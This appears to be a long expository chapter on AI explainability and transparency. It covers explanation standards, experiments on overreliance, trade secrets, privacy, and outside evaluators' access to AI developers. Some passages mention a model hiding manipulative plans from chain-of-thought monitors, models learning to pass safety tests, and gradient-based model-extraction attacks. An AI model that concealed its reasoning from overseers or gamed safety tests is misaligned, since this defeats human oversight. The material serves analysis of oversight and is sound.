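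The US standards institute NIST took a different approach and described what any good explanation needs. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that an explainable system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its output or its process (explanation)
- give them in a form the intended audience understands (meaningful)
- describe correctly how it produced the output (explanation accuracy)
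- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough (knowledge limits)

The last principle is unusual because it sometimes calls for the system to give no answer. If the bank's model was trained only on data from salaried people, it should refer a self-employed applicant to a loan officer instead of scoring her.

The second and third principles can conflict. A complete account of a complicated model may be accurate but mean nothing to the applicant, and a sentence she understands will leave things out. Phillips and colleagues accept this and give the example of a neuroscientist who describes a finding in detail to a colleague and more simply to a student. This works only if the simpler version is still true. "Your debts lowered your score most" leaves out her income, which is fine, but it would be false if her missed payment had mattered more.

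An earlier draft sorted explanations by purpose. According to *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a commentary on the draft, one of the five types was meant to "generate trust and acceptance by society", and another to benefit the system's owner. Companies do give explanations for these purposes, but one written to win trust may leave out what a person would need to decide whether to trust the system. The final report discusses purpose more generally and gives examples such as finding faults and checking compliance with regulations.

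The newest of these standards, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), comes from the two main international standards organizations and is also a European standard. It mainly sorts the information, under four levels:

- context, including labor practices and environmental effects
- the system, including its intended purposes, its limitations and the uses it is not meant for
- the model, including its algorithm and the data behind it
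- the datasets, including where they came from and their known biases

It also discusses how needs vary between audiences. The bank could use the list to decide to tell loan officers about the system's limitations and give auditors the history of the data. With shared terms, the bank could ask its supplier for a specific item and know what it should receive. But the list has no heading for the reasons behind a single decision, so a bank could fill in every part and still be unable to tell the applicant why it refused her.

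### A short answer that opens onto more

A company can serve mixed audiences by layering its explanations, as SAP's design guidance advises. Everyone sees a short answer, and anyone who wants more can open the next level of detail. The applicant's letter might link to the full calculation, and a further link could lead to the model's test results for a journalist or a curious customer.

With layering, a company doesn't have to guess what each reader knows. The accountant can open the calculation, and an applicant who only wants a review can stop at the phone number. Short first layers also suit urgent messages. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which doesn't say why forecasters issued it. They add that a little more information may help with people who have learned to ignore such warnings.

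The weakness is that many people never open the second layer. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them have an error in their debt record. If the letter states the debt ratio and 60% of those 50 notice the mistake, the bank will hear about 30 errors. If the figure is behind a link that only one in ten of them opens, the bank will hear about three, even though it has disclosed the same information.

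Smith and colleagues' survey suggests that this is a real problem. Privacy information was one of the features end-users cared about most, but AI tools mostly put it in policies and settings panels, and 80% of builders and 66% of end-users said it was available to them. It makes sense to put in the first layer whatever a person would lose most by missing, even if the company would rather say something else. For the applicant, that means the main reason for the decision, the figures most likely to be wrong, and how to ask for a review and the deadline for doing so. The bank can also count how many people open each layer, and if hardly anyone opens one that many people need, it can move the contents to an earlier layer.

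A chatbot could replace some of the links. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in conversation, asking questions back as a person would. Today's chatbots can hold such a conversation, so the applicant could ask whether the bank had counted her car loan. The chatbot should look up the answer in the bank's record of the decision, since it might otherwise invent a plausible one. The review deadline should still be in the letter, because she may not know to ask about it.

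## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations often help people understand an AI system, but in many experiments they did not help people notice when the system was wrong. Explanations worked better when people could check them quickly.

A company can have several reasons for explaining its AI, and an explanation that serves one may not serve another. The bank might want its loan officer to understand how the model scores applicants, or to make better decisions with the model than without it. It might want her to rely on the scores when they are right and doubt them when they are wrong. It might also want the applicant to be able to contest a refusal. Most of the experiments are about people in the loan officer's position. They often measure overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

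### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

Seeing how a simple model works can make people worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

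People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this in the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

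Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before learning about the model. For a loan officer, a warning that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants might therefore be more useful than the whole scorecard.

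This weakens one of Rudin's arguments for interpretable models, that people can spot mistakes in them. It doesn't refute the argument, because the participants were members of the public assessing a dozen apartments, not engineers examining a model they had built.

But professionals can also miss a model's problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The exercise contained six common problems, and the data scientists noticed 2.5 of them on average. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made being 38 look like a cause of high income, and only four of the 11 noticed. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that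 such a widely available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct ones, but both groups rated it about equally ready for use. A bank that gives its model team such tools could run a similar test by planting a fault and counting how many members find it.

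### Better decisions or just more agreement?

In the many studies that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often, and they would be more accurate still if they left the decision to it.

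To avoid this problem, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its level of confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a law school test question.

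People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. When they also saw an explanation, they got 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on the AI less.

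Whether an explanation like this improves decisions depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it leads a loan officer to accept 90% of the model's correct recommendations instead of 80%, but also 60% of its wrong ones instead of 40%. If the model is right nine times in ten, her share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 85%. If it is right only six times in ten, her share falls from 72% to 70%. In both cases she catches fewer of the model's mistakes, which hurts applicants it has wrongly rejected. A bank that measured only overall accuracy might not notice this.

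### Getting people to check

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general idea of whether to follow the AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

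| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Made to pause or act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pause helped people resist bad suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on meals where the AI was wrong. Over all meals, the pause made almost no difference, because it also made people less likely to follow good suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got the whole task right (the ingredient and its best replacement) 11% of the time with a pause, compared with 2% without one. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

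In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain from it. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

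Highlighting the AI's path to the exit reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way out alone was hard, but did not clearly reduce it in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size, presumably because following them took so much work. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In one version, the path turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, though with so few people the true rate is probably not zero.

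Mazes are an unusually good case for explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so the explanation showed the mistake. Most explanations of loan decisions don't reveal mistakes this way. An applicant could be told "Your debts lowered your score most" whether or not they would have repaid the loan. But a loan officer can check a debt ratio of 45% against a recent bank statement, so the bank could show her the two side by side.

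### Explanations written by language models

These experiments used systems much simpler than today's, such as a formula with at most eight inputs, a small text classifier or a simulated AI. Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so these results may not apply to them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could follow them but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, had a high school education. Each saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

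| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, but their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the reasoning accepted more of the correct answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. The group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, seven points below the group that saw the answer alone. But each group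 made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so that difference could easily be chance.

Written reasoning can help people find a mistake they are able to recognize. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on problems including arithmetic and logic puzzles, in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. People identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time when the reasoning began with a plan. They also reported errors in correct reasoning more often when it began with a plan (19.2% of cases, compared with 7.7%). These percentages are rough because the sample was small and each person looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats.

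These two experiments fit the idea that explanations help people who can easily check them. Someone who can do arithmetic can check each step of an arithmetic problem, but many of the people judging the entrance exam answers could only decide whether the reasoning sounded right. A customer who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may be in the same position.

People may also check an explanation less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that agreement caused them to miss the errors.

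*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a better result for explanations from a small study in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions on a specialized task called trust evaluation. With a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the model was better at the task than the volunteers, they may have improved just by agreeing with it more, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues identified.

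Sources may help more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and others in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while providing sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. This makes sense because a reader can open a source and look for the claim, whereas an explanation may only repeat the mistake.

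Evidence is mixed on whether showing people an AI's confidence helps them. People in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did well when they saw the AI's confidence, but for the review tasks the researchers had first adjusted the figures to match how often the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation. Language models often overstate their confidence, according to research cited by Palod and colleagues, so a company should test the figures before showing them to customers.

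A customer probably can't judge from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. In another study that Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful ones just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

### What if transparency lowers trust?

More information can make people trust a system less, especially when they are unhappy with the result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people taking an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. One group saw only the final grade. A second group also read how the adjustment worked, and a third also saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

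Among people whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 when they saw only the grade, 3.72 when they also saw the explanation, and 2.77 when they saw the original grades as well. The amount of information made no clear difference to trust among people who got about the grade they expected. Kizilcec concludes that designers who want trust should provide neither too little transparency nor too much.

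This is good advice only if trust matters most. Someone who wants to contest a grade needs the original grades, because they might show that one grader gave her essay a zero and the others liked it. Her trust would fall, but she would have a good reason to ask for a review. The experiment didn't test whether the grades were fair or whether anyone could contest them successfully. It was also small, and the explanation that raised trust described the adjustment favorably, as a correction for bias.

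Merely disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied how people react when someone discloses that they used AI for their work. Their article *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

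This is awkward for a company that promises transparency to win trust, because a company that cared only about trust might prefer not to mention its AI at all. IBM put both "trust" and "transparency" in the title of its 2017 announcement, implying that the two go together.

The researchers reply, in an article on a University of Arizona website, that trust falls even further when other people expose the use of AI. But this makes disclosure the better strategy only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure lowers investors' trust in a firm by 18% and exposure lowers it by twice as much. If the chance of exposure is below one half, the firm would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet. The loss of trust from disclosure may also shrink as AI becomes more common, though nobody knows yet whether it will.

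A company therefore needs a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on winning trust. The students who didn't know about the AI trusted their professor more, but they were missing a fact that mattered to them. If the AI graded badly, the students who knew about it were right to trust the professor less, and if it graded well, the professor could show them how often its grades matched those of human graders. A company can aim to help customers judge when to rely on its systems, and accept that some will rely on them less.

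### Matching the explanation to the reader and the task

The evidence supports different explanations for the loan officer and the applicant. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model, so she would probably benefit from warnings about unusual applicants and from confidence figures that the bank has tested. The bank could also ask her to record her own judgment before she sees the score. This takes time and can make people reject good advice as well as bad, so the bank might ask only in close or unusual cases.

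The applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, not whether to follow advice. She can easily check the letter for a wrong figure, such as a debt ratio that still counts her repaid car loan, and she has a strong reason to do so. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, an explanation should work well here, but that prediction comes from experiments with mazes. The bank could test it by including the figures in half of its refusal letters and counting how many real errors each group of applicants reports.

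Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much the person already knows. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the model's answers correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, but only 61.5% of the time with arguments for and against. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time with both arguments, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. These subgroups were small, but the results suggest that companies should let experts skip explanations they don't need.

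Companies shouldn't choose an explanation just because people like it. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan but found errors more easily in the plain version. They also rated the one-sided argument as more helpful than the two-sided one. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

Microsoft's 2022 standard required teams to test whether people could interpret a system's behavior. The people who saw the two-fact apartment formula would probably have passed such a test, but they were worse at correcting the model's mistake. A bank should also test its explanations on wrong outputs. It could give loan officers 100 old applications, 20 of them with scores it knows are wrong, and show the explanation to half of the officers. If those officers accept more of both the 80 good scores and the 20 bad ones than the other officers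 do, the explanation is making them agree with the model more without helping them tell which scores are wrong.

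## When may a company hold an explanation back?

A company may hold back part of an explanation if giving it would do real harm. A competitor could copy the model, a stranger could learn about people in the training data, or someone could use the details to cheat or attack the system. These dangers rarely justify withholding the whole explanation, because usually only certain numbers or instructions are harmful. The company can leave those out and still tell people why it made its decision.

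### A prison sentence and a trade secret

The best-known dispute over a secret model began when a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, the risk-scoring system Rudin criticized. The scores put him at high risk of offending again. CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) says Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighed each fact about him, because its developer considered this a trade secret. He suspected that the software counted his sex against him, and he appealed.

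Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Loomis in 2016. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's summary, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the judges held that he could review and challenge the scores, even though he couldn't challenge the calculation. They also noted that the sentencing court had used COMPAS only to "corroborate" a sentence it would have imposed anyway. The judges held that counting his sex made the tool more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that he had not shown that the sentencing court relied on his sex.

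The right to challenge a score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what raised it. Loomis could deny that he was a high risk, but he couldn't point to a weight that was wrong. The argument that the score changed nothing is better, but if that's true, it's unclear why the court needed the score.

The judges set limits for later cases. Courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including one, quoted by the eDiscovery Daily Blog, that the "proprietary nature of COMPAS" has prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors. In effect, a court may consider a score that the defendant can't examine, but may not let it determine the sentence. A company could adopt the same rule for its own secret models, though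 a judge who has read "high risk" may find it hard to ignore.

The developer of COMPAS had a real interest in keeping its weights secret, because a rival could have used them if they had appeared in a public court file. But a court can show a secret to the defendant's lawyer and an expert and forbid them to pass it on. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered the company Cybergenetics to disclose its DNA analysis code to the defense, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a court or regulator may examine an alleged trade secret and decide how much of it to release. Loomis also wanted to know whether COMPAS counted his sex. The developer could have answered yes or no, which would have been of almost no use to a rival.

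### How an explanation can give away the model

Some explanations let a competitor copy a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. Many explanation tools for images are based on gradients.

The bank's scorecard shows why gradients are revealing. Its formula was 0.5 + 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments. If income rises by one, the score rises by 0.04 for every applicant. The gradient is therefore (0.04, −0.06, −0.8), which is the list of weights. In symbols, if *f(x) = w · x + b*, then the gradient of *f* is *w*. An applicant who received these three numbers and her score of −1.4 could work out the remaining 0.5 and so have the whole model.

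A competitor who saw only scores would need them for at least four applicants, because the formula has four unknown numbers. For a model with 1,000 inputs, the competitor would need 1,001 scores but still only one gradient. The shares in a feature attribution can be just as revealing. The applicant's debt ratio was 15 points above the average applicant's, which lowered her score by 0.9, so the formula's weight on debt ratio is −0.9 divided by 15, or −0.06.

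More complicated models take more work to reconstruct. Suppose the bank also subtracted 0.1 for every point of debt ratio above 40. The gradient for debt would be −0.06 below 40 and −0.16 above it. Someone who gets different gradients at 20 and 70 knows that the rule changes somewhere in between. She can ask about 45, then keep asking about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after six questions she has located it to within one point. The difference between the two gradients is the extra weight.

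Milli and colleagues proved that a version of this method can copy a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds one such change of slope. The number of queries needed depends on the number of units in the network, not the number of inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that a copy of one network for reading handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. For two larger image networks, with a lower accuracy target, gradients cut the number of queries to roughly a tenth.

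Counterfactuals can reveal how a model works too, because the smallest change that reverses a decision shows where the model's decision changes. *SoK* lists an attack that used them to reconstruct decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method.

But most of these attacks need precise numbers, and usually answers about many cases that the attacker chooses. A bank that tells an applicant "your debts lowered your score most" provides neither. It can rank its reasons without giving the amounts, round the figures in its counterfactuals, and limit how many applications one person can submit. Milli and colleagues were mainly worried about online services that would return a gradient for any input a customer sent. They also noted that there is no agreed measure of how good an explanation is, so it is hard to weigh its value against the risk of copying. Their results justify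 keeping gradients from the public, but not withholding the main reason for a rejection from the applicant.

### Why developers hide their models' reasoning

Developers of language models have a similar worry about the chain of thought their models write. A competitor can train its own model on this text, and that model can learn more from it than from the answers alone.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the user's experience. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as plans to manipulate the user. It did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, because the model might then learn to leave out those signs. But it also did not want to show customers the unpolished reasoning.

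In 2026, developers still reserved raw chains of thought for selected outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes raw chains of thought as part of the "privileged access" that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, negotiated in November. Developers can't hide the reasoning of models that anyone can download in this way, because users run those models on their own computers.

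The monitoring argument is a good one, but secrecy makes it harder for companies that use these models to check the reasoning. An insurer might search the reasoning behind its refused claims for any mention of nationality. If its supplier provides only summaries, and a summary leaves out that mention, the insurer will miss it. The final answer is a poor substitute, since Young found that it mentioned a hint far less often than the reasoning did. For decisions about people, a supplier could give the insurer's auditors the original text under a contract that forbids them to train a model on it.

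### Explanations that reveal other people's data

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examines whether an explanation could reveal that a particular person's record was in a model's training data. That fact can be sensitive even if the record stays hidden. If a hospital trained a model only on patients of its HIV clinic, an employer who learned that a job candidate's record was in the data would know that the candidate had been a patient there.

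An explanation can reveal whether a person's record was used to train the model. Some explanations include gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Training tends to push the records a model learns from away from the line between yes and no, so their gradients are often close to zero. Gradients are more often large for records the model wasn't trained on. An attacker who already has a person's details can enter them, look at the size of the gradients, and make a better guess than she could without the explanation.

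*DeepLeak* (2026) describes several later attacks, including inferring a person's race or gender from an explanation and working out their private data from Shapley values. With the bank's scorecard, for example, anyone who knows the weight for debt (−0.06), the average debt ratio (30) and the applicant's share (−0.9) can calculate that her debt ratio is 45. Even global explanations can reveal whose records a model learned from.

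Companies can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the output. But the noise can make an explanation wrong. The applicant's debts lowered her score by 0.9 and her missed payment lowered it by 0.4. If the noise shifted each figure by 0.3, they could become 0.6 and 0.7, and the bank would tell her the wrong main reason.

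It is usually better to control who can ask about whom than to withhold explanations. Privacy attacks are most dangerous when anyone can enter anyone's details and receive precise figures. An applicant who receives one letter about her own application learns very little about other borrowers. But an insurer that explained a customer's premium by showing her the records of similar customers would be disclosing other people's data.

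### When applicants learn the rule

Milli and colleagues mention that people may game a model more easily once they know how it works. If the bank announced that its model gives lower scores to people who apply at three in the morning, those people would apply at noon instead. Their scores would rise, but they would be no more likely to repay, and the time of application would soon stop predicting repayment.

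If a bank announces that debts lower an applicant's score, some applicants will pay off their debts before they apply. Their scores will rise because they have become safer borrowers, which is good for them and for the bank. Disclosing the rule does harm when people can change the score without changing what it is meant to measure.

People can change many facts about themselves either in substance or only in appearance. A loan applicant can pay off her credit card, or she can move the debt to her husband's card until the loan comes through. Suppose publishing the bank's lending rule lets 400 more people qualify, and the bank needs at least 80% of them to repay. People who paid off their debts repay 90% of the time, and people who hid them repay 70% of the time.

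| | 300 paid off debts, 100 hid them | 100 paid off debts, 300 hid them |
|---|---|---|
| Number who repay | 340 | 300 |
| Share who repay | 85% | 75% |
| Does the bank gain? | Yes | No |

In the second case the bank could keep the rule secret. It could also make the debt harder to hide, for example by checking six months of bank statements instead of one day's balance. That would protect the bank even if the rule leaked.

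Secrecy doesn't stop everyone from gaming a system. A broker who submits hundreds of applications can work out what the bank rewards, but someone applying alone can't. People also can't game a system through facts they can't change. Loomis could not have altered his sex or his past offenses after reading COMPAS's weights, so the developer could hardly have used gaming as a reason to hide how those facts counted.

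Fraud detection is a much better case for secrecy. If a bank announced that it investigates transfers above €9,000, criminals would send €8,900. If the bank blocks a customer's honest transfer, she still needs to know that it was blocked and how to show that it is genuine, but she doesn't need to know the threshold.

### Details that would help an attacker

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It says some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive.

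The risk of misuse usually comes from the details. Suppose a developer pays testers to trick its chatbot into helping with a crime, and 12 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The developer can publish that number, describe in general terms what the testers tried, and say whether it has fixed the problem. The exact wording of the 12 successful attempts would help attackers, so the developer should keep it private at first. Once the problem is fixed, publishing the wording could help other developers find the same problem in their own systems.

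So this reason for secrecy is often temporary. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly give the company time to repair it before they publish. Permanent secrecy would also leave customers with only the company's word that its safeguards work.

Anthropic mentions misuse and commercial sensitivity together, but the two reasons don't justify withholding the same things. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model would interest a competitor much more than a criminal. A company that withholds something should say which reason applies, because readers may accept only one of them.

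### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Companies also have reasons for secrecy that they are less likely to state. A bank may fear that publishing its error rates for men and women would help a refused applicant sue it for discrimination. It may have found that it gave wrong explanations for a year and fear that a newspaper will report it. Some of this caution is understandable, since a reporter can quote an accurate figure misleadingly. But if the applicant would deserve to win, the only harm the bank avoids by preventing her lawsuit is having to compensate someone it wronged.

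A company is unlikely to admit that it withheld something out of embarrassment, so outsiders have to judge by its behavior. One clue is whether it withholds good news as well as bad. If a bank publishes its model's accuracy every year until the figure falls, and then calls it commercially sensitive, the sensitivity is probably an excuse. A company should also be able to say who could misuse the information and how, which will be difficult if its competitors already publish the same thing. If its reason is good, it has less to fear from showing the material to someone who can't profit from it.

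Even with these clues, it can be hard to tell. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a longer, private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two "plausible". METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

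The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Still, it's hard to see how knowing that the figure was close to two could have helped a competitor. The omission mattered to readers who wanted to know how near Anthropic was to its own warning levels. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to hide its doubts, and the company let METR read about them.

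### Showing everything to a few outsiders

The main answer to these conflicts is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. The public gets a summary. A few outsiders see the evidence behind it, having agreed to keep it confidential, and tell the public whether the summary is fair.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories set in advance, and it decides which information belongs in them.

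A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms and considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

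| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
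| What the outsiders can say about this | Whether the company removed anything and whether their findings depended on it | How removals affect their conclusions | Whether removals affected their conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo's term about unfavorable findings addresses the concern that OpenAI might withhold findings to avoid embarrassment. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind an unfavorable finding if that evidence is confidential. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers will read what the public can't. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves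 the staff Transluce sends.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept the promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also has only six weeks, though it and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### When the public gets only the verdict

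Little evidence may reach the public under such an arrangement. For example, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

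METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had published only its own summary. But METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and no outsider can now check. Anthropic hasn't always withheld this much. For a review of its February 2026 report, METR read a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

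Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on private judgments of this kind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could check, and a model that does well on a safety test may just have learned to pass the test. This weakens Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners. An examiner can work in private partly because the accounting rules she applies are public and other experts have argued over them for decades. Evaluators of advanced AI are still working out their methods, and other researchers can't improve those methods if they never see the evidence.

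Someone must also act on what outside evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

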